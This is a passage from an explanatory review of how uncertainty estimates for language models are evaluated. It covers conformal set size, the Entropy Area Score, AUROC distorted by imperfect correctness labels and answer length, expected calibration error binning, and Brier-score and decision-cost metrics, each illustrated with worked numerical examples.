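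The method starts with a conformal score, which is higher for options that fit the question worse. The simplest score, known as LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifiers), is one minus the probability the model assigns to the option. The researcher computes the score of the correct option for each of n calibration questions. For a 90% target, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉th smallest score, which is the 91st when n is 100. On a new question, the set contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer on average.

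Set size depends on a model's accuracy as well as on how spread out its probabilities are. Suppose that models C and D both give the three options on every question probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so both have an entropy of 0.90. C's most probable option is right on 95 of 100 calibration questions, and its second most probable on the other five. The 91st score is then 0.4, and C's sets contain one option. D's most probable option is right on 65 questions, its second on 30 and its third on five. This lower accuracy alone raises the 91st score to 0.7 and the size of D's sets to two options.

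Suppose D's probabilities become 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 while its accuracy stays the same. Its entropy falls to 0.39, but its sets still contain two options, so dispersion has no effect on set size in this simple case. In real data, the probabilities vary between questions, and both dispersion and accuracy affect the average set size.

### Set size as a benchmark of uncertainty

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, used set size to compare open models. Their five tasks had 10,000 questions each, with six options per question, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. They used half of the questions for calibration and half for testing, with a 90% target. They concluded that more accurate models can be less certain, that larger models can be more uncertain than smaller ones, and that training a model to follow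 instructions tends to make it more uncertain. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen was more accurate than the 14-billion version on reading comprehension and on choosing a reply in a dialogue, but had larger sets on both.

Ye and colleagues regarded set size as a reliable indicator of uncertainty because the sets contained the right answer about as often as they should. But *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) points out that this rate is guaranteed for any score function. A model that ruled out the last two options, which are never right, and scored the other four at random could reach the 90% target with an average of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 options per set. MPT-7B, whose accuracy averaged 27%, had an average set size of 3.57.

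The choice of conformal score affected the results more than the headline findings suggest. Ye and colleagues averaged LAC with APS (adaptive prediction sets), which adds up the probabilities of all the options at least as likely as the one being scored. APS can produce larger sets than LAC even when a model's top option is always correct. Suppose such a model gives its top option a probability of 0.97 on 80 of 100 calibration questions, and gives the options 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 on the other 20. LAC keeps one option every time. APS has a threshold of 0.97, so it keeps a second option on those 20 questions (0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90), and the average set size rises to 1.2.

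Something similar seems to have happened to Qwen-14B on commonsense inference, where it was the most accurate model. Its sets averaged 1.01 options with LAC, the smallest of 11 models, but 3.03 with APS, the sixth smallest. Its APS sets contained the right answer 99.2% of the time, so they were much larger than the 90% target required.

This undermines some of the evidence that a more accurate model can be less certain. Ye and colleagues give four examples of a clearly more accurate model with larger prediction sets, but three of them no longer hold if LAC is used alone.

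| Task | More accurate model | Less accurate model | Set sizes, LAC and APS averaged | Set sizes, LAC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Qwen-7B (55.2%) | Llama-2-7B (45.6%) | 3.26 and 3.20 | 2.82 and 3.05 |
| Commonsense inference | Qwen-14B (91.0%) | Yi-6B (76.5%) | 2.02 and 1.88 | 1.01 and 1.53 |
| Dialogue response selection | InternLM-7B (43.7%) | MPT-7B (24.4%) | 3.63 and 3.59 | 3.54 and 3.62 |
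| Document summarisation | InternLM-7B (34.4%) | Falcon-7B (24.7%) | 4.47 and 3.92 | 4.43 and 3.93 |

The comparison between Qwen-72B and Qwen-14B also averages the two scores, so APS might explain part of the result. Across all five tasks, the published average set sizes rank the 11 models in almost the same order as accuracy does, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Set size is meant to add information beyond accuracy, so a correlation this high indicates poor discriminant validity.

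Ye and colleagues present set size's dependence on accuracy as an advantage. Entropy stays the same when the same probabilities move to different options, even if the model becomes wrong as a result. They consider this a defect, which it is if uncertainty means the chance of error, but not if it means dispersion. To compare set size with entropy, they converted InternLM-7B's entropy to perplexity, which can be read as an effective number of options. InternLM-7B was more uncertain about question answering than commonsense inference by set size (3.49 against 3.28), but much less uncertain by perplexity (2.89 against 3.97).

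Set size helps predict whether a model's answer to an individual question is correct. When Ye and colleagues grouped InternLM-7B's answers by the size of their LAC sets, accuracy fell from 80% for sets of one option to 13% for sets of six. This supports using set size to decide which of a model's answers to check, but gives weaker support for using it to rank models.

A 2024 survey, *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, describes average set size as a measure of the conformal predictor's efficiency, which depends on both the model and the score function. Set size is also related to uncertainty. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) cites a result that uses it to put an upper bound on how much uncertainty about the right answer remains once the question is known. This bound can be loose, and a poor score function makes it looser. *COPU* (2025) still takes the larger sets of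 two Llama models as a sign of greater uncertainty in their outputs.

### Checking one proxy against another

A metric that needed only one run would save the cost of repeated sampling. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Under the Curve*, propose one for reasoning models, called the Entropy Area Score. At each position in the model's reasoning, they append the marker that introduces a final answer and compute the entropy of the model's next token. They then add up the entropies over all positions. A model that settles early on one option gets a low score, and a model that keeps switching gets a high one. (If the answer has several tokens, they also supply all but the last token of the correct answer, so the score then depends on information that the model did not produce.)

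Zhu and colleagues tested the Entropy Area Score by running a 14-billion-parameter model 64 times on each of 198 science questions from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and computing the entropy of its final answers to each question. The score's correlation with answer entropy was 0.60 for this model and 0.54 for an 8-billion-parameter model. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.68. Zhu and colleagues concluded from these results that the score is a reliable proxy for uncertainty.

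The correlation of 0.60 is decent convergent evidence if the aim is to measure dispersion, as Zhu and colleagues say it is. But the two metrics share only 36% of their variance, so they aren't interchangeable on individual GPQA questions. The correlation also doesn't establish that either metric captures the chance of error. Of the 60 questions with the lowest answer entropy, the model got four wrong every time.

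Question difficulty may also contribute to the correlation, because hard questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more varied answers, and a sum over positions tends to grow with length. Response length alone correlated less well with answer entropy, so length cannot be the whole explanation. But averaging over positions, which removes the direct effect of length, also weakened the correlation, so length probably contributes. Cronbach and Meehl's invented test gained support from its correlation with an established anxiety scale because that scale had evidence of its own. Answer entropy would need similar evidence before a correlation with it could establish much about a new metric.

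Zhu and colleagues trained models on the 5,000 examples with the highest Entropy Area Scores, which raised AIME scores by 1.2 to 2.3 points over training on random examples. Choosing the longest examples also helped, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, and did slightly better than the new metric in one of six comparisons. This is evidence that the metric can pick useful training data, but not that it measures uncertainty.

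*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking uncertainty metrics by changing the model's temperature, to avoid depending on either correctness or an older metric. Because this is an experimental intervention, it can provide evidence that a correlation between two scores cannot. But temperature directly controls the randomness of the output, and a metric could respond to that randomness without responding to gaps in what the model knows.

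### Whether the estimators agree

If these estimators measured the same thing, they should at least agree on the same questions. Ghosh and colleagues compared three of them: stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations). They used 500 questions for each combination of model and task, covering factual recall and mathematics. Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the probe and was nearly unrelated to sampling agreement.

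The probe and sampling agreement correlated moderately in most combinations, partly because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree. The probe may also have picked up features of the question. On most of the factual-recall sets, a classifier that saw only the question's words did about as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where it worked.

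The correlation between stated confidence and the probe also depended heavily on how it was calculated. It rose from 0.086 to 0.83 when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the scores to match observed accuracy before correlating them, separately for each combination of model and task. They attribute most of this rise to differences in difficulty. The adjustment makes both scores high where the questions are easy for a model and low where they are hard, so the pooled scores can correlate even if the two measures differ on which answers are doubtful. Much of the 0.83 is therefore what Campbell and Fiske call a method effect.

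The studies also differ on which estimator is most useful. Ghosh and colleagues found that sampling agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Meyer and colleagues found the reverse when they tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. All three further samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, so sampling agreement could not flag those errors. With so few errors, the size of the difference is uncertain. The studies also used different models, prompts and numbers of samples, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

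Kim and Kang's experiment removes many of these differences, because it kept the answers, the stated confidence and the correctness labels fixed and changed only the context in which token probability was computed. When that context was the bare question, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Token probability rose to 0.76 when it was computed after the original prompt. The better estimator changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset by a margin larger than statistical noise. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for a short guess, without asking for confidence, was enough to remove the average advantage of stated confidence.

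## Judging uncertainty estimates by whether the answer was right

Because a model's uncertainty has no true value to check against, researchers usually test whether an estimator's scores predict mistakes. Of the 159 papers on uncertainty estimation that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 evaluate estimators against correctness. Of those, 81 report only ranking metrics such as AUROC, which depend on the order of the scores but not on their values. Far fewer papers use other targets. For example, eleven test whether the scores predict if the text supplied with a question supports the answer, and three test whether they predict if the question is well posed.

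Testing against correctness requires a label for every answer. Labeling is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for free text, where "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both right but only one matches the reference answer exactly. Researchers therefore need a correctness function, a procedure that decides whether a generated answer counts as correct. Liang and colleagues note that papers often don't state which function they use, and that researchers then compare results based on different definitions of correctness. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that the choice of function can change which estimator looks best.

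### AUROC with imperfect labels

The AUROC that researchers would like to know uses true labels:

AUROC = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | hᵢ = 1, hⱼ = 0)

In this formula g is the uncertainty score, and h is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The AUROC that they can compute replaces h with ĥ, the label from the correctness function:

Estimated AUROC = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | ĥᵢ = 1, ĥⱼ = 0)

How far apart these two numbers are depends on the kind of mistakes that the correctness function makes.

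Suppose that the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, as when a tired annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button. Among the right answers, the mislabelled ones are then no more or less uncertain than the rest, and the same goes for the wrong answers. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to

Estimated AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(AUROC − 0.5)

where a is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and b is the share of answers marked incorrect that really are incorrect. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.71, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 gets 0.64. Both look worse than they are, but the better one still comes out ahead. This holds whenever a + b is more than 1, because a and b are properties of the correctness function and are the same for every estimator. Santilli and colleagues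 describe AUROC as noisy but unbiased in this case. That is true of the ranking, but the values themselves move towards 0.5, and the smaller gaps mean that researchers need more answers to detect them.

Mistakes that correlate with the uncertainty score are worse. If the correctness function tends to accept wrong answers when the score is low, or to reject right answers when it is high, the estimated AUROC is higher than the true one. The opposite pattern makes it lower. The shift can differ between estimators and so change their ranking, and more data will not correct this bias.

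Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, and it is a method effect in Campbell and Fiske's sense. They claim in the abstract to prove that any mutual bias skews the rankings, but their derivation supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because a bias that raised every estimator's AUROC by the same amount would not change their order.

### How answer length misleads the evaluation

The main source of mutual bias in the paper is the length of the answer. Long answers tend to have a lower sequence probability, as "It is Paris" did earlier, so they look less certain. Several popular correctness functions also give long answers low marks. One of them is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Recall is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is its length divided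 by the number of words in the answer. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. Several papers, including the one that introduced semantic entropy, used 0.5 as the threshold for a correct answer, so this answer would be marked wrong.

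The invented example below has four answers and uses the same threshold.

| Reference | Model's answer | Words | F1 | Overlap label | True label | Further samples that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1 | 1.00 | Correct | Correct | 10% |
| William Shakespeare | The play was written by William Shakespeare | 7 | 0.44 | Incorrect | Correct | 20% |
| Battle of Hastings | Battle of Bosworth | 3 | 0.67 | Correct | Incorrect | 60% |
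| Jupiter | Saturn is the largest planet | 5 | 0.00 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 80% |

Suppose the model gives every word a probability of 0.9. The sequence probabilities are then 0.90, 0.48, 0.73 and 0.59, which differ only because the answers differ in length. The last column shows a second estimator, the share of further samples that give a different answer.

With the true labels, sequence probability ranks two of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. Disagreement ranks all four correctly and scores 1. With the overlap labels, sequence probability scores 1 and disagreement drops to 0.75. The ranking of the two estimators reverses because the overlap rule labels a long right answer as wrong and a short wrong answer as right.

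### Testing the effect on real models

Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, on four question-answering datasets. They asked the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, which is longer than a typical reference answer. They compared eight uncertainty estimators under seven correctness functions, keeping the answers and the uncertainty scores the same. Some functions count shared words, some compare embeddings (numerical representations of the text), and some ask another language model to judge.

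The ranking of the estimators changed with the correctness function. Sequence probability, perplexity (which corrects for length) and trained probes moved the most. Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length as an estimator. Length did about as well as some real estimators when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. If length had done well because longer answers were wrong more often, it should have done well under the judge too.

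This is good evidence of mutual bias, though the experiment did not vary answer length alone. A more direct test would compare short and long wordings of the same answers to see whether the ranking of estimators changed. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same bias may explain why sequence probability ranked so well in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 comparison of estimators.

To find out which correctness functions to trust, four annotators labelled each of 450 answers, 150 from each of three datasets. They were told to ignore their own knowledge and judge only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. An answer that agreed with the reference was therefore labelled correct even if the reference was wrong.

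The two language-model judges agreed best with the annotators. One was Qwen2.5-72B, a general model prompted with the question and both answers. The other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next, with a threshold that required every word of the reference to appear in the answer. These three functions also ranked the estimators more consistently than the others.

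Most of the word-overlap and embedding functions agreed poorly with people, and much of the disagreement came from the threshold. Published evaluations have used F1 thresholds from 0.1 to 1. The best threshold depended on the dataset and on how wordy the answers were, and a bad one could give nearly every answer the same label. Sometimes no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. In the four-answer example, the wrong answer about Bosworth has a higher F1 than the right answer about Shakespeare, so any threshold that accepts the right answer also accepts the wrong one.

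Overlap labels also disadvantage some estimators for a reason unrelated to length. Semantic entropy is designed to ignore differences in wording. Liang and colleagues point out that an estimator that ignores wording cannot fully predict a label that depends on it.

### Language-model judges and their limits

Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language-model judge where possible and checking it against human labels before applying it to a new task. ROUGE-L recall takes less compute and does not depend on the length of the answer, but an answer such as "Paris, Lyon or Marseille" gets full marks if any one of the cities is correct. On this evidence, a judge is the better choice for short factual questions. However, all 450 human-labelled answers came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to the same family as the larger judge. Agreement between the judge and the human labels might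 be lower for other models or for longer tasks such as summarisation.

A judge can also share biases with an estimator, for example when the same language model judges the answers and helps to compute the uncertainty scores. Santilli and colleagues expect this to matter less than length does, because good judges make few mistakes. But even a few mistakes can distort a comparison if they all favour the same estimator. Suppose that 100 right and 100 wrong answers have uncertainty scores spread evenly over the same range, so that the true AUROC is 0.5. If the judge's only mistakes are to accept the five wrong answers with the lowest scores, the AUROC rises to about 0.55, even though 97.5% of the labels are right. This case is extreme, but competing estimators often differ by less than 0.05 in AUROC.

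In their own experiment, Santilli and colleagues trained one of their probes on labels from Qwen2.5-72B, the same model that later judged the answers. That probe could have learned the judge's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, which would raise its score under that judge.

Other shared factors are harder to spot than length. Rare words may lower an answer's probability and also reduce its overlap with the reference. When a model states its confidence in words, its vocabulary or style might influence both the uncertainty score and the judge. Santilli and colleagues suggested these possibilities but did not test them.

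### Rankings under other scores and other questions

Removing the correctness threshold does not make the ranking of estimators stable. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2026), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, extended AUROC to correctness scores with many levels. Their measure takes pairs of answers with different correctness scores and counts how often the better answer has the lower uncertainty, giving more weight to pairs further apart in the correctness ranking. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used the measure to compare five estimators under four correctness scores, with three models and three sets of questions.

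The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Eccentricity, degree and eigenvalue each summarise how similar a model's sampled answers are to each other. BERTScore compares embeddings, while METEOR and ROUGE-L match words.

| Correctness score | Eccentricity | Degree | Eigenvalue | Answer likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.682 | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.715 | 0.713 |
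| METEOR | 0.662 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.621 | 0.645 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.791 |

Answer likelihood ranks first under BERTScore, second under ROUGE-L and last under METEOR, though its lead over semantic entropy under BERTScore is within statistical noise. The best estimator changed with the correctness score in five of the nine combinations of model and question set. Walz and colleagues consider their results somewhat robust because the scores often agree and ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 give nearly identical numbers. But ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 both count shared words, so their close agreement is unsurprising.

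The question set made an even bigger difference. On SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage, the degree estimator's uncertainty scores for Llama-2-7B were better than chance under BERTScore (0.624), but the same scores were worse than chance under METEOR (0.458). On the other two question sets, no estimator fell below chance under any of the correctness scores. Walz and colleagues suggest that reading comprehension makes a model uncertain about the exact wording of an answer as well as its content. The three models are old, and none of the four correctness scores was a language-model judge, so the choice of correctness score may matter less in current evaluations.

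Marking students' work avoids most of the difficulty with free text, because the model's output is a number. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 uncertainty estimators, using 14 models that marked students' answers to 14 questions. Each model marked each answer five times, on a scale from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, and a mark counted as correct if it matched the human one. Some estimators used only the spread of the five marks, while others compared the models' explanations for their marks.

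The entropy of the marks had the best average rank by AUROC, but that average was 4.71 out of 14, so it was often not the best choice. The best estimator that used the explanations averaged 6.97, and semantic entropy over the explanations came last with 9.95. Li and colleagues note that in open-ended question answering, by contrast, methods that compare meanings often do better. The rankings varied most between questions, less between models and least between ways of prompting.

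The best choice of estimator also seems to depend on how accurately the model marks. With Stable LM 2 1.6B, which marked least accurately, estimators based on the marks beat those based on the explanations. With Gemini 3 Flash, which marked most accurately, the explanation-based estimators did better, and Li and colleagues think this is because its explanations were more coherent. They recommend switching to the explanations once a model marks accurately enough, but the comparison covers only two models and two datasets, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

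Even with human marks, someone has to decide what counts as an error. AUROC treats a mark that is off by one the same as a mark that is off by three. When Li and colleagues used a related measure that accounts for the size of the error, mark entropy's lead over the best explanation-based estimator shrank from 2.26 ranks to 1.25. Anyone choosing an estimator would do better to test it on their own model and questions, with their own definition of an error, than to rely on a published ranking.

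### Confident errors and lucky guesses

Perfect labels would remove mutual bias, but uncertainty and incorrectness would still be different things. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, as in the ten-run entropy example. Conversely, a model that guesses between two options is right about half the time, and it is just as uncertain when it is right as when it is wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60, it would give the same answer every time; 54 of these answers are right and 6 repeat a misconception. On the other 40, it picks at random between two options and gets 20 right. An estimator that measures dispersion perfectly gives a low score to the 60 settled answers and a high score to the 40 guesses. Its AUROC is only 0.75, with ties counted as half. Now suppose a second estimator has learned to recognise the topics of the six misconceptions and also gives those answers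 a high score. Its AUROC is 0.86, although it assigns high uncertainty to answers that the model would never change.

The second estimator is better for deciding which answers a person should check but worse for studying how settled the model's answers are, and a comparison by AUROC would still rank it higher. This matters in practice because researchers train many of the probes surveyed by Liang and colleagues on correctness labels. Those probes may learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong without measuring its dispersion. Liang and colleagues accept correctness as a target when only the output matters, but call for new targets when the concern is the model's internal uncertainty.

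The example also shows why AUROC is hard to compare between models. The same perfect measure of dispersion would score higher on a model with fewer misconceptions. Lucky guesses also limit the score, even if "uncertainty" is defined as the chance of being wrong. An estimator that gave the exact chance of error on each of the 100 questions would reach an AUROC of 0.90, because nothing distinguishes the 20 lucky guesses from the 20 unlucky ones in advance.

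## Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model is from being calibrated. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so if it gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, even though all the answers with 98% confidence are wrong.

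### Sorting answers into bins

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used bins of equal width and this formula:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size.

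The invented example below has two models that each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| F | 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.1 |
| F | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.1 |

With ten bins of width 0.1, each row falls in its own bin. E's ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, and F's is 0.10. With two bins split at 0.5, all the answers fall in the upper bin. E's average confidence there is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.70, so its ECE drops to 0.05, while F's stays at 0.10. Which of the two has the lower ECE therefore depends on the number of bins.

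The two-bin result is misleading because E is underconfident at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.9, and these errors mostly cancel when they share a bin. Narrower bins prevent this, but each contains fewer answers, which causes a different problem.

### Noise in small bins

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an ECE above zero, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to its answers and is right 80% of the time. The expected gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.13 with five answers in the bin and about 0.014 with 500. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that the plain estimate of ECE is too high by amounts that may differ between models. For example, a model that spreads its answers over many bins has fewer in each, so it may look worse than a model that uses only two or three confidence levels.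 *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that statistical tests based on the plain estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

Kumar and colleagues estimate the excess and subtract it. They treat the accuracy in each bin as the centre of a normal distribution, draw new accuracies from it many times, and compute the ECE each time. If the original ECE is 0.08 and the recomputed ones average 0.11, the extra noise has added 0.03, so the debiased estimate is 0.05. They call this a heuristic. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with a faster, direct calculation.

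Debiasing removes noise but doesn't stop opposite errors in the same bin from cancelling, so with two bins model E would still look better calibrated than it is. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies a version of ECE that squares the gaps, and finds that the estimate for a miscalibrated model can stay biased by an amount that depends on the number of bins. Proximity-informed ECE bins answers by both confidence and how close the input is to other data, so opposite errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs are less likely to cancel.

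Where the bin edges fall can matter as much as how many bins there are. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers a confidence of 0.49 and 50 wrong ones a confidence of 0.51. With two bins, the edge at 0.5 separates the groups and the ECE is 0.51. With five bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.4 and 0.6 and the ECE is zero. Smoothed versions of ECE avoid edges by comparing each answer with others of similar confidence, giving the closest ones the most weight. Distance-based versions measure how far the confidences would have to move for the model to be perfectly calibrated, a distance of at most 0.01 here.

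### From image classifiers to language models

Naeini and colleagues introduced ECE in 2015. Guo and colleagues popularized it for neural networks two years later. They compared a 5-layer image classifier with a more recent 110-layer one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy.

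They also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, usually removed most of the excess confidence. It divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. This changes the confidence but never the predicted answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used the same correction when comparing models, because general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences in calibration.

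Plain binned ECE is still common despite the alternatives. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty estimators for language models using ECE and maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) also report ECE in *ECUASn*, though they argue for replacing it. Neither comparison includes a smoothed or distance-based version among its main metrics.

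### Perfect calibration without information

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its stated confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it gets 70% of questions right and states a confidence of 0.7 every time. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero however the researcher draws the bins. But because every score is the same, the scores don't help a user decide which answers to check, and their AUROC is 0.5.

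Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) faced a similar problem in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, where they trained probes on easy questions. A probe that sees almost no errors in training may learn to assign high confidence to every answer. To prevent this, they impaired the language models while training the probes, and chose the amount of impairment that gave the most varied confidences.

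A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster can expect to do best on by reporting the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty for stating c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

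The last term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c equals p.

If answers with the same stated confidence form a group, the Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Group k has nₖ answers, confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, and a is the overall accuracy. The calibration term grows with the gaps between confidence and accuracy, much as ECE does. The resolution term lowers, and so improves, the score when a model uses different confidences for groups that differ in accuracy. The base-rate term depends only on how often the model is right.

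The table adds two models that also have an accuracy of 70%. Model G's stated confidence is always 0.7. Model H's is 0.5 on half the questions, of which it gets 50% right, and 0.9 on the other half, of which it gets 90% right.

| Model | ECE, two bins | ECE, ten bins | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.265 |
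| F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |

ECE cannot distinguish G from H, but the Brier score favours H, whose confidence is informative. F ties with G because its confidence carries a little information but is slightly miscalibrated. (E gets the same credit for resolution as F, even though it is right less often when it is more confident. The resolution term ignores the direction of the difference, and E pays for its mistake in the calibration term.)

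The Brier score is harder to interpret when models differ in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95 confidence scores 0.0475, far better than H, although its confidence doesn't help identify its errors.

### Rank reversals between AUROC and ECE

Ou and colleagues tested 21 estimators on trivia questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. The table shows five of them, with their ranks among the 21. The language model, a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B, wrote out its reasoning before answering questions from TriviaQA. NumSet counts the different meanings among several sampled answers, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether further samples are consistent with the answer.

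| Estimator | AUROC | Rank | ECE | Rank | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumSet | 0.846 | 1 | 0.347 | 13 | 0.275 |
| Degree | 0.844 | 2= | 0.134 | 3= | 0.165 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.820 | 6 | 0.431 | 16 | 0.346 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.806 | 7 | 0.088 | 1 | 0.160 |
| Maximum token probability | 0.465 | 19 | 0.204 | 6 | 0.250 |

SelfCheckGPT is much better than maximum token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE is more than twice as high. This is probably an artefact of maximum token probability giving nearly every answer a confidence of 0.5. That would explain why its Brier score is exactly 0.250, with no variation, since (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are both 0.25. It would also put all the answers in one bin, which would explain why the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin equals the average gap. The ECE of 0.204 for maximum token probability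 would then show only that the model was right about 30% of the time.

The larger Qwen3-4B was right on about 45% of the same kind of question, which happens to be closer to 0.5. For this model, maximum token probability had the lowest ECE of all 21 estimators, at 0.048, but its AUROC was 0.479. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have meant choosing an estimator that is slightly worse than chance at finding errors.

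The reversal between NumSet and semantic entropy is more convincing. NumSet has a higher AUROC, but semantic entropy has a much lower ECE, and both differences are larger than the reported margins of error.

NumSet produces a count, which has to be converted into a probability before ECE can be calculated. A conversion that keeps the scores in the same order can change ECE a great deal without affecting AUROC. The ECE in the table therefore depends on the conversion as well as the estimator, and doesn't show that NumSet is a poor measure of uncertainty. Ou and colleagues list NumSet, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy as methods for ranking answers, not for producing calibrated probabilities. Stating a confidence of 0.3 for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.21, better than NumSet or SelfCheckGPT, though both give far more information about which answers are wrong. Recalibrating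 them on held-out questions would probably help considerably.

Some of the other results suggest that the conversions were inconsistent. When ECE and the Brier score use the same confidences, ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. The five rows above satisfy this limit. But when Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics problems without reasoning, the eccentricity estimator had an ECE of 0.426 and a Brier score of 0.0285, whose square root is 0.17. The eigenvalue estimator's ECE also exceeds the limit with Llama-3.2-1B. Either the two metrics used different confidences or some of the figures are wrong, so small differences in these calibration results don't deserve much weight. The degree and eigenvalue estimators, which Ou and colleagues rank best overall, do well on both AUROC and ECE in the TriviaQA comparison.

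### Scoring the user's decision

Estienne and colleagues start with a user who decides from a confidence score whether to accept an answer or reject it, perhaps by passing the question to a person. There is no penalty for accepting a right answer, a penalty of 1 for accepting a wrong one, and a penalty of γ for rejecting any answer. The best policy is to accept when the chance of error is no more than γ. If γ is 0.2, for example, the user should accept answers with confidence of at least 0.8.

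Different users have different rejection costs, so Estienne and colleagues average the user's cost over all values of γ, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. They call the resulting family of metrics ECUASₙ (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems). These metrics are proper scoring rules that penalize both wrong answers and poor confidence estimates. For free-text answers with n = 1, the cost of an answer with confidence c is (1 − c)² if it is right and 1 + c² if it is wrong, so the average is the Brier score plus the error rate. With n = 0, the cost is 1 − c for a right answer and 1 − c − ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The cost of a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 is then 4.6, compared with 1.98 when n = 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

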